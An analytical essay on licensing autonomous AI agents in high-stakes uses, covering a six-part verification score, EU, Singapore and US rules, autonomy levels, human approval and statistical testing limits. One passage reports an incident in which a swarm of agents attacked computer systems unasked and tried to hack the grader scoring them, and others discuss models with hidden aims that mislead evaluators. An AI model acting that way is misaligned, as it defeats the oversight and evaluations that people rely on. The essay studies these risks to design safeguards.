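Six conditions follow from the ways deployments fail, and strength on one cannot make up for the absence of another. The authorisation should cover a defined domain, because the system's ability varies between tasks. Someone independent should be able to check the developers' results, because developers have a stake in them. The deployer should monitor performance, which can change after release. Somebody has to be responsible for harm, people affected need a way to challenge decisions, and the deployer must be able to revoke permission when new evidence arrives.

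### Verification Coverage, with an example

Konrad and colleagues turn the conditions into a measure called Verification Coverage. For a deployment d, an assessor gives each of six components a score v, which is 1 if the component is present and sufficiently documented and 0 if it isn't. The result that matters is the lowest score:

VC_min(d) = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

A single zero is enough to withhold authorisation. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to renew routine blood-pressure prescriptions without a pharmacist approving each one. An assessor might score the application like this:

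| Component | What the assessor asks | The hospital's evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the authorised purpose? | In a pilot, 98 percent of requests were for listed drugs, and the agent passed the rest to a pharmacist | 1 |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs, even as models become more capable? | Separate software checks every dose, and pharmacists re-examine a random sample | 1 |
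| Monitoring maturity | Would the hospital detect failures and gradual changes? | The monthly sample is large enough to detect a doubling of the error rate | 1 |
| Accountability clarity | Who answers for the deployment? | The chief pharmacist | 1 |
| Contestability | Can patients get reasons and appeal? | Patients receive reasons for a refusal, and a pharmacist decides appeals within a day | 1 |
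| Revocation readiness | What would make the hospital restrict or stop the agent, and how? | Managers will suspend it "if serious concerns arise" | 0 |

With equal weights, the average is 5/6, or 0.83, but the minimum is 0, so the hospital cannot go ahead. It has no threshold for suspending the agent, no named person to make that decision and no time limit for acting on it. The hospital could commit to suspending the agent within an hour of a second wrong dose in any month, put the on-call pharmacist in charge of that decision, and keep enough staff to take over the work. A perfect account of the agent's circuits would not have changed the score. Konrad and colleagues allow assessors to publish a weighted average for convenience, but only alongside all six scores.

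The rule is strict. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 62 had documents containing a prospective study for surveillance after release. If the documents are a fair guide, about nine in ten would score 0 on monitoring.

It is surprisingly lenient in another respect, because verifier strength depends on whether someone can check the outputs, not on how many are right. Once the hospital had fixed its withdrawal plan, the prescription agent could get one dose in 20 wrong and still score six out of six. Konrad and colleagues say that passing only permits an institution to consider a deployment, and that the institution must still judge the remaining risk. A hospital would therefore need to set a maximum error rate separately. The scores also depend on cut-offs that the paper does not supply. For example, domain coverage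 is naturally measured as a percentage, and an assessor has to decide whether 90 or 98 percent is enough.

### How far the comparison with surgeons holds

Exams work for surgeons partly because examiners and candidates have the same kind of mind. A person who can repair an artery can almost certainly count the swabs afterwards, so the board can test a few skills and infer the rest. The board can't safely make that inference about a model, because models' abilities are uneven, as Konrad and colleagues emphasise. One of their two arguments therefore weakens the other. A model's exam has to cover much more of the job, and a good result is weaker evidence about anything left out.

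Surgeons also have familiar reasons to be careful, including the prospect of losing their licence. Liability may lead a hospital to supervise a model properly, but there is no reason to assume it deters the model.

Speed matters too, because a fast agent can harm more people before anyone discovers a fault. If a fault harms one patient in 200 and takes a week to discover, a surgeon who operates on six people that week will probably harm none of them, but an agent that handles 20,000 cases will harm about 100. The agent's volume should also make the fault easier to spot, if someone is looking and the harm shows up quickly. When a wrong decision takes months to have an effect, the higher volume mostly increases the number of people harmed.

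Surgeons mostly fail independently of one another. If 1,000 hospitals each employ a surgeon with a 1 percent chance of some serious blind spot, about ten hospitals will have a problem, and it is extremely unlikely that 50 will. If all 1,000 instead use the same AI model, and that model has a 1 percent chance of a serious blind spot, there is a 99 percent chance that no hospital has the problem and a 1 percent chance that every hospital does. The average number of affected hospitals is ten in both cases, but a failure across a whole country at once is a realistic risk only with the shared model.

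Verification Coverage does not capture this risk, because it assesses one deployment at a time. All 1,000 hospitals could score six out of six without anyone noticing how many depended on the same model. Someone who can see the whole sector, probably a regulator, would have to track that number.

Copies of a model can also act together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". The agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the grader scoring them. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but says that similar, less severe incidents have happened there too. Surgeons sometimes cover for colleagues, but medical boards do not expect them to coordinate attacks on examiners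 in large groups. A check on agents is independent only if the agents cannot access it and it does not rely on a copy of the same model.

The model has some advantages over a surgeon. A developer can test it on 100,000 recorded cases before it treats anyone and repeat those cases after every update, which no surgeon could do. A developer that hosts the model can also withdraw every copy within minutes. The comparison with surgeons is a good argument for licensing, but an AI licence should require much broader testing than a surgeon's and limit how many cases the system handles before its first review.

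### Whether other evidence can rule out hidden aims

Konrad and colleagues accept that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, but argue that understanding a model is not enough to control it. They cite the 53-point gap that Basu and colleagues reported between what a medical model represented internally and what it flagged. They consider mechanistic evidence necessary where it is "the uniquely reliable signal", but not sufficient as a universal condition.

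The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Basu and colleagues studied whether researchers could correct a model's mistakes, but a regulator would only need to detect that a model is deceptive to refuse it. The gap would therefore be irrelevant even if there were no problems with how they calculated it.

The scoring system also does not reflect this concession. If inspection is necessary in some cases, deployers in those cases should have to provide white-box evidence, but none of the six components requires it. A deployment could therefore score six out of six without any. Konrad and colleagues do not say which uses would need inspection.

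One classification divides checks into formal, empirical and institutional. Formal checks, such as proof assistants and type checkers, give a decisive answer within a defined system. If an agent writes a mathematical proof and a sound checker accepts it, the proof is correct. The agent's hidden aims then matter little, as long as it cannot tamper with the checker and the theorem is the one people wanted proved. Empirical checks, including clinical trials, software test suites and monitoring in the field, only sample behaviour, so a model that recognises the sample can mislead the people relying on it. Institutional checks, such as appeals against a refused loan, depend on somebody noticing that a decision was wrong.

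The dispute is therefore most serious for agents, such as one that controls part of a power grid, whose work people can check only by sampling and whose mistakes they cannot undo. Neither good behaviour in tests nor a clean white-box result rules out a hidden aim. The remaining option is to give the agent less power. Konrad and colleagues recommend something similar for domains where no plausible check exists. There, a model could still advise a named person who makes the decision, but could not act on its own.

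### Permitting use now and requiring inspection later

The Federation of American Scientists memo treats interpretability as a way to get more AI into high-stakes use. It quotes a 2021 warning from the US National Security Commission on AI that leaders will not adopt systems that are unpredictable or routinely fail. To speed up interpretability research, the memo recommends grants, prizes and tax credits. It also recommends agreements under which government laboratories and AI companies would attack systems meant for high-stakes use, then use interpretability to fix the weaknesses they find.

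The memo also recommends that federal agencies favor interpretable systems when they buy AI, by counting opacity as a cost. An agency might add $2 million to a $10 million bid for an opaque system, making it more expensive than an $11 million bid for one that auditors can inspect. But nobody can yet justify the $2 million figure. The memo acknowledges that a ranking of systems by interpretability is hard to define at present, and suggests that work on standard measures could begin, though it may be premature.

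In 2025, Amodei opposed a legal requirement, "at least at this stage", for similar reasons. Amodei argued that the practice of scanning models was so undeveloped that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do", and wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability before a release. Amodei also expected formal interpretability tests to become a key part of how Anthropic decided whether to deploy its most capable models.

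How long "this stage" will last is uncertain. In the same essay, Amodei bet "strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. The Federation of American Scientists memo attributes the 5-to-10-year figure to "AI companies", but its only citation is Amodei's essay. The figure is an April 2025 forecast by one executive, whose company sells AI and hoped to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability.

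In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring the results. This shift makes a complete account of a large model look more distant, although it may produce useful diagnostic tools sooner. In September 2026, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* still described a full mechanistic understanding of agents on long tasks as "far beyond current capabilities".

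Amodei has since come to support binding rules, but not compulsory inspection. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and that the government be able to block a release. The elements he listed do not mention interpretability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he wrote that avoiding loss of control depends partly on how well developers can look inside a model. None of that essay's five principles for legislation names interpretability, although "testing and auditing" could include it. Amodei, one of the best-known advocates of interpretability, is now fairly close to Konrad and colleagues on what the law should require today.

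In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) writes that Amodei wants to slow the development of new capabilities, and that interpretability is one of four areas that would benefit from the extra time. Ball objects that work in all four areas produces knowledge that stays inside the company and gives users nothing to read before they decide whether to trust an output. Likewise, better interpretability at Anthropic does not help a hospital choose a system unless Anthropic publishes the results in a form the hospital can use.

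If regulators wait to require readable internals until the methods for reading them are ready, nobody has to say when that is. Once hospitals and banks depend on opaque agents, a new requirement could force them to remove working systems, and their suppliers would have a strong incentive to argue that the methods need a few more years. A regulator who chooses to wait should therefore write down the test for readiness now.

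Recent papers suggest what a condition of deployment could include. Basu and colleagues want regulators to demand evidence that a tool helps people detect and correct errors, rather than assume that a transparent design is enough. Lan and colleagues propose an auditing standard and suggest that researchers refine it together through continuous review. *Explanation Multiplicity* supplies the most concrete criterion, that separate auditors examining the same model should reach the same conclusion. A regulator could also set a minimum detection rate for problems planted without the auditors' knowledge, and a maximum rate of false alarms.

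Regulators could introduce the requirement in stages. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* considers it realistic in the near term to study particular mechanisms, such as the circuits that make a model follow harmful instructions or suppress oversight. A regulator could require a check for one of these mechanisms as soon as the check passed the readiness test, without waiting for a complete account of the model. In the meantime, developers can disclose which white-box checks they ran and what they found. A serious adverse finding should delay deployment until someone has explained it, but a clean result should not justify giving an agent more freedom while the check's detection rate is unknown.

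## Setting the permitted use: stakes, autonomy and human approval

A hospital that wants to use an AI system should define its permitted use before anyone tests it, including how much the system may decide on its own and which actions need a person's approval. Both depend on how much harm an error would cause.

### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers graded automation by level long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, it adopts a newer scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the user's role.

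| Level | User's role | How the user and the agent divide the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks for approval only in specified risky situations |
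| 5 | Observer | The agent acts alone, and the user can only monitor it |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its ability. A very capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Autonomy is also separate from the tools an agent can use. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy and very little power. A permission should therefore specify both the level of autonomy and the tools.

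Regulators who adopt this scale should note that "user" can mean another AI agent. A system could therefore be classed as level 4 without any human approving anything, so a licence should name the human role that gives approval. Regulators should also check that someone can take over the work directly, because a level 3 user can pause the agent and request changes but may not be able to take over.

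### What an error would cost

The levels don't measure stakes. An agent that tidies a calendar and one that adjusts insulin doses could both be at level 5. A decision-maker also needs to know how severe an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it would affect and how long someone would have to intervene.

Reversibility is easy to misjudge. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Article 7 of the EU AI Act, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists criteria for adding uses to the high-risk list. Under those criteria, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

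IMDA describes how one company, Dayos, applied such tests when it replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60 percent of tickets by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve the fix before the agent acts. The agent does not work on the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

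Dayos reports annual savings of $121,000 in licence fees, but no error rates. It also classes access requests as fully reversible, which is doubtful. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted to the wrong person, but that person may already have read a confidential file.

Dayos's three questions also leave out the number of people affected, which a volume limit can reduce. If an agent renews 400 prescriptions a day and staff take three days to discover a fault, 1,200 patients have been exposed to it. With a limit of 50 renewals a day, that number falls to 150.

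### How the EU, Singapore and the United States classify uses

The EU AI Act classifies a system mainly by its purpose. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to high-risk status. One covers products that fall under listed EU safety laws and need a third-party assessment, and AI systems that serve as safety components of such products. An amendment reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu defines safety components to include those whose failure endangers people's health, even if they serve another purpose.

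The other route covers specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only listed uses within these areas can count as high-risk under this route. For example, the list includes scoring a person's creditworthiness but not a company's. The duties apply from December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products.

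The provider, usually the developer, defines the system's purpose, but a disclaimer in its terms of service isn't enough to avoid the rules. If the provider markets a general-purpose agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the agent as high-risk.

Adding a person to approve the system's outputs does not change its class either. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed use only if the system does one of four limited jobs: a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has finished, detecting patterns in past decisions for a person to review, or preparing material for an assessment. A system that files visa documents into fixed folders could qualify, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" could not. No system that profiles people qualifies. The European Commission also treats linked agents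 as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting the work among them.

The European Commission's *Article 14* (legal text as of 27 July 2026) requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively, with oversight that matches each system's risks, autonomy and context. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and override it or halt it "in a safe state". They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not require anyone to approve individual actions, except that two people must verify certain biometric identifications.

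Awareness of automation bias may not help a reviewer much if they have ten seconds for each case. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, a hospital decides how many approvals each pharmacist must handle.

Singapore's framework is guidance for organisations. Its current version dates from May 2026 and was updated in June. Organisations assess the impact and likelihood of a failure for each use, as the framework has no fixed list of high-risk uses. Impact depends on factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data and whether it can change records or only read them. Likelihood rises with autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to untrusted outside systems. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and regular checks on whether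 the approvers are still doing their job.

US federal agencies follow a White House Office of Management and Budget memorandum dated 3 April 2025 (AGORA, *Memo 25-21*, 2025). It calls an AI use "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that some categories, including patient diagnosis and treatment, are high-impact. For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and offer affected people a human review where appropriate. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment. Agencies must stop any use that does not meet the requirements.

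| | EU AI Act | Singapore's framework | US memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a use high-risk | Its purpose is on a list, or it belongs to a regulated product | The organisation's own assessment of impact and likelihood | The output is a principal basis for a significant decision |
| Does human approval lower the rating? | No, although the limited jobs above are exempt | Yes, by reducing autonomy | Not by itself |
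| Human control | People can override and stop the system | Approval at important checkpoints | Suitable oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Who must comply | Providers and deployers | Nobody, since it is guidance | Federal agencies, except intelligence agencies for these rules |

The American definition leaves some room for evasion. An agency could argue that an official makes the decision and the AI's output is only one factor, even if the official accepts that output nearly every time. Agencies can also waive requirements that would seriously impede critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. Their small scale limits the harm, but the agency knows least about how the system behaves at that stage.

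### Limits the agent cannot talk its way around

An operator can tell an agent in its prompt never to delete records, or give it an account that cannot delete them. IMDA recommends the second approach wherever possible, because an agent can ignore or lose track of an instruction, and an attacker can override it. The same reasoning applies to the scope of the task. If the agent may renew only 12 drugs, the prescribing software should reject a request for any other drug, whatever justification the agent gives.

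Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the tools and data it needs for its task. IMDA adds that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have, and that each agent should have its own identity so that staff can trace its actions. An agent that uses a doctor's login has no identity of its own, and it also has more access than it needs if the doctor can do much more than the task requires.

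Caps on spending and volume limit how much damage an agent can do before anyone notices. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Each month, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total, set at base salaries plus a margin. Protected hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The cap would stop a tenfold overpayment, but it would not by itself stop the agent from paying one employee's salary to another.

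Approval before an irreversible act is useful only to the extent that the agent then does what the person approved. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without asking. Approval to edit them lasts for one session, while approval to run a type of command can be permanent within a project. In one of Tencent's examples, a developer has approved a command for fetching documentation, and a similar command later includes an extra instruction to write a file. CodeBuddy's monitoring can ask for fresh approval, but only if it detects the difference. For a drug or a payment, it is safer for each approval to cover one patient and dose, or one recipient and amount.

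Stopping an agent mid-task can cause harm. Suppose an agent replaces a prescription by cancelling the old one and then issuing a new one. If a pharmacist stops it between the two steps, the patient has no prescription. The hospital could avoid this by making the agent issue the replacement first, or by having the prescribing software make both changes together. The stop button should also cut off the agent's access rather than send it a request to stop. IMDA suggests denying the agent's actions by default if its supervisors cannot be reached.

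### Requiring evidence at the point of action

These limits control which actions an agent can take, but they don't check whether the facts justify a particular action. An agent with permission to prescribe may request a plausible drug in the correct format without checking whether it interacts with the patient's other medicines. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes using software to require independent evidence before an agent takes a consequential action. Institutions already govern doctors and financial officers partly this way, and the method does not depend on the agent's reasoning.

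In this design, the agent can plan however it likes but has no power to carry out the designated high-risk actions. To prescribe a controlled drug, it follows these steps:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do to a separate program, the hub. The hub issues a random identifier for the request and lists the evidence required.
2. The agent asks independent services for that evidence. One confirms details from the patient's record, another checks for drug interactions, and a third confirms that the prescriber's licence is valid.
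3. Each service signs its answer with a secret key that the agent does not have. The signature covers the request's identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot alter the answer or reuse it for another patient.
4. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. If anything is missing, out of date or unsatisfactory, it refuses.
5. If the request passes, the hub carries out the action itself or gives the agent a narrow, single-purpose permission. It records the evidence and the decision in a log that reveals any later tampering.

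A model that has deceived its evaluators still can't forge a licence check, so the proposal helps against some of the hidden aims that neither testing nor inspection can rule out. But it protects only against what the rule covers. The example rule for prescribing requires a valid licence, a clear drug interaction check and a patient aged at least 18, with further conditions for controlled drugs and transferred patients. It doesn't check the dose, so a request for ten times the correct amount could pass unless the interaction service happened to catch it.

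Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub cannot establish whether a rule is right, whether a signed fact is true or whether the agent is acting for the reason its user intended. An agent could also pursue a harmful goal through steps that are each legitimate. The proposal includes working demonstration software but no hospital trial. Its checks also add delay and cost, so it suits a few serious actions better than thousands of trivial ones.

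### When human approval works

Human approval is supposed to catch what fixed rules miss. In the data-labelling experiment described earlier, people corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when correcting them took more effort. Studies of doctors suggest that expertise helps but does not solve the problem.

The closest study to the prescription example is *Automation bias: Empirical results assessing influencing factors* (2014), by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. They gave 26 British general practitioners 20 hypothetical prescribing cases. The doctors chose a prescription, saw computer advice and could then change their minds. The advice was wrong in six cases. Overall, it raised the share of correct prescriptions from about 50 to 58 percent, but in 5.2 percent of all cases, a doctor changed a correct prescription to an incorrect one.

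Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists were told came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, each experience group rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, 25 percent among the moderately experienced and 46 percent among the very experienced.

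The two results are not directly comparable, because the tasks and measures differ. They may also differ partly because the general practitioners had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this kind of design in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 participants who chose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to request it. Participants relied on wrong suggestions less with these designs than when they were simply shown a suggestion and an explanation. They tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so a hospital that surveys its staff to choose an approval screen may choose a less effective one.

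Approval also works better when the reviewer is good at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when they were not. This is a problem for using approval as a permanent safeguard, because models keep improving and reviewers mostly don't. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model may still be worth having to catch rare, serious errors, but should then concentrate on those.

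All of these experiments involved advice on separate cases, not approval of an agent's actions over months of work. Human approval could easily work less well in real deployments. IMDA notes that people are especially likely to trust a system too much after it has performed reliably, and a good agent might make a mistake in one case in 100 instead of one in three.

To detect this, IMDA suggests tracking how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change the agent's actions. Very short review times are a useful warning. The rejection rate is harder to interpret. If the agent is right 99 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer has the same 1 percent rejection rate as a careless reviewer who rejects 1 percent of actions at random.

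Planting errors gives a clearer answer. A hospital could add 100 deliberately wrong renewals to the approval queue over a month, with a separate block to keep them from reaching patients. If pharmacists caught 90, the hospital could estimate that they catch about 83 to 94 percent of errors of that kind.

### One prescription system at three levels

The hospital that wants an agent to renew blood-pressure prescriptions receives 400 requests a day. The agent reads each request and the patient's record, then prepares a renewal or passes the case to a pharmacist. In every version of the system, the agent may handle only adults who take one of 12 listed drugs, have had a recent blood-pressure reading and kidney test, and are not pregnant. It may not start a drug, stop one or change a dose.

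In the EU, the agent would probably be high-risk as a medical product if it needed a third-party assessment. A pharmacist's approval would not change that, and the exemption for preparatory tasks does not apply to the product route. In a US federal hospital, the presumption for patient treatment would apply if the agent's output were a principal basis for the decision. The practical conditions change much more than the legal class.

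| Condition | Drafts only | Acts after approval | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Read records and save drafts | Send a renewal after a pharmacist approves that patient, drug and dose | Send a renewal after separate services confirm the required facts |
| What the pharmacist does | Decides first, then compares the draft and issues the prescription | Approves or rejects each renewal | Handles exceptions and can cancel a renewal before the patient collects it |
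| Main danger | The pharmacist copies a wrong draft | The pharmacist approves without checking | A fault affects many patients before anyone notices |
| Volume limit | What pharmacists can decide themselves | What pharmacists can check properly | 50 a day at first |
| Evidence needed to start | Drafts are accurate enough to save time | Pharmacists catch planted errors | The error rate is acceptable without a reviewer, and the checks and stop button work |
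| If no pharmacist is available | Drafts wait | Renewals wait | The agent stops sending renewals |

Only the version that acts alone needs a delay. If the pharmacy holds each renewal for four hours, staff have time to cancel it before the patient has the tablets and it can no longer be undone. Pharmacists would also check a sample of completed renewals.

Having a pharmacist approve every renewal is safer only if the hospital pays for enough time to check each one. At 90 seconds each, 400 approvals take ten hours of a pharmacist's day. Cutting the check to 15 seconds brings the total under two hours, but leaves time for little more than reading the drug's name before approving it.

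Suppose the agent gets 1 percent of renewals wrong, which is four a day at full volume. If pharmacists review carefully and catch three-quarters of the errors, one gets through each day. If they hurry and catch only a quarter, three get through. If the agent acts alone and automatic checks stop nine errors in ten, about one gets through every two or three days. On these invented figures, the system is safest without human approval.

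The automatic checks can stop only errors that somebody has anticipated and written into a rule. If a patient adds a message to the request saying that they have been fainting when they stand up, the drug and dose will still match the last prescription, and every check may pass. A pharmacist who read the message would probably suspect that the patient's blood pressure is too low. The hospital could therefore let the agent act alone only on requests without a message and send the rest to a pharmacist.

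## How much testing can establish

Before the hospital lets its agent renew prescriptions alone, it needs to know how often the agent makes a harmful error. Suppose the hospital requires a rate below 1 in 10,000. Even that limit would allow up to about 15 harmful errors a year at 400 renewals a day. But to show through testing alone that the agent meets it, the hospital would have to check about 30,000 cases and find no harmful errors.

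### What a clean run proves

Let p be the chance that the agent makes a harmful error on any one case. The chance that it gets through n cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how many clean cases the hospital needs, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for n:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. If a system handles n cases without an error, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free cases, or about 300 days of testing if staff can check 100 cases a day.

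The 95 percent figure means that an agent with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that this agent is safe enough, which also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before the test.

If the agent makes one harmful error during the test, the hospital needs more cases to establish the same limit. The chance of at most one error in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 4.74/p. The hospital therefore needs about 47,000 cases, or 474 days. With two errors, it needs about 63,000 cases.

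The hospital should choose the length of the test in advance. If it plans to stop after 30,000 clean cases but continue to 47,000 if there is a single error, it gives a bad agent two chances to pass. An agent at the limit would then pass about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The hospital also has to allow for errors that the staff checking the cases miss. If they catch only three-quarters of the errors, it needs 40,000 apparently clean cases instead of 30,000.

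Good agents can fail the test too. An agent with an error rate of 1 in 20,000, half what the hospital allows, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error. For a 90 percent chance, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 300,000.

### Why very safe systems are so hard to test

Engineers met this problem in aircraft software decades ago. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

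They asked what an observer with no other evidence should expect after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model, the chance that it runs for a further t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. The observer must therefore see a billion hours without a failure, about 114,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more. The same reasoning applies to the hospital. After 30,000 renewals without a harmful error, and with no other evidence, there is about an even chance of one in the next 30,000, which take 75 days at full volume.

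As engineers find and fix faults, further gains in reliability take more testing, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one military-style command and control system, fixing faults raised the estimated average time between failures from 289 to 1,054 units, a bit less than fourfold, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

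*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, makes a similar calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that autonomous cars were no worse, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. If the cars' death rate equaled that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough for a comparable claim about injury rates.

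One engineer objected to these figures on a system safety mailing list in December 2025, asking why anyone would use only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to permit in large numbers. A large fleet would cover the miles faster, but only after someone had allowed it on the road.

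The robotaxi company Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, but while already in service. By Waymo's own comparison, they had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

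Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars have been safer than human drivers where they operate. It is weaker evidence about deaths alone, which Waymo groups with serious injuries, and about other places. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The record also couldn't have helped anyone decide whether to allow the first driverless car. Waymo says it uses other evidence to judge whether each version is "safe enough" before releasing it.

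### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are independent of one another and randomly sampled from real use, and that the system doesn't change. Strigini concedes these assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic. The assumptions fail in several ways for autonomous AI systems.

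Developers replace models faster than the hospital can test them. A 300-day trial of Claude Opus 4.6 that started at its release in February 2026 would have finished around December, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 and then Fable 5.2. Strictly speaking, the test has to start over with each new version. Even a repair can require a restart because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do.

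The hospital could insist on keeping the version it tested, if the developer continues to offer it. It could also save its 30,000 cases and rerun them on each new version, which might take hours instead of months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier article, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible. But the main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and the software marks the answers correctly. A developer could also tune new versions to cases it has seen before.

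Adding a tool changes the system even if the model stays the same. If the hospital later lets the agent send messages to patients, the agent's 30,000 clean renewals provide no evidence about whether those messages are safe.

Rare situations may never come up in the test. If one of the 12 permitted drugs is recalled once every few years, a 300-day trial may not include a recall, and an agent that missed one could send out dozens of wrong renewals in a day. Testing also establishes less about small groups of patients. If 2 percent of patients take an unusual combination of medicines, the trial includes only about 600 of their renewals, and finding no errors among them shows only that the error rate for that group is below about 1 in 200.

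Repeated cases also make the test look bigger than it is. The 30,000 renewals might come from 7,500 patients who each renewed four times. If the agent's errors depend mostly on what is in the patient's record, the repeats add little evidence, and the real bound is closer to 1 in 2,500.

A second check is worth having, but it doesn't replace the long test, because the hospital still has to measure how often the agent and the check fail together. If the two fail independently, an agent that gets 1 case in 100 wrong and separate software that misses 1 error in 100 should together let through only 1 error in 10,000 cases. The hospital could then verify each part with a few hundred cases. But in experiments that Littlewood and Strigini describe, programs written by separate teams to do the same job failed together more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for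 everyone.

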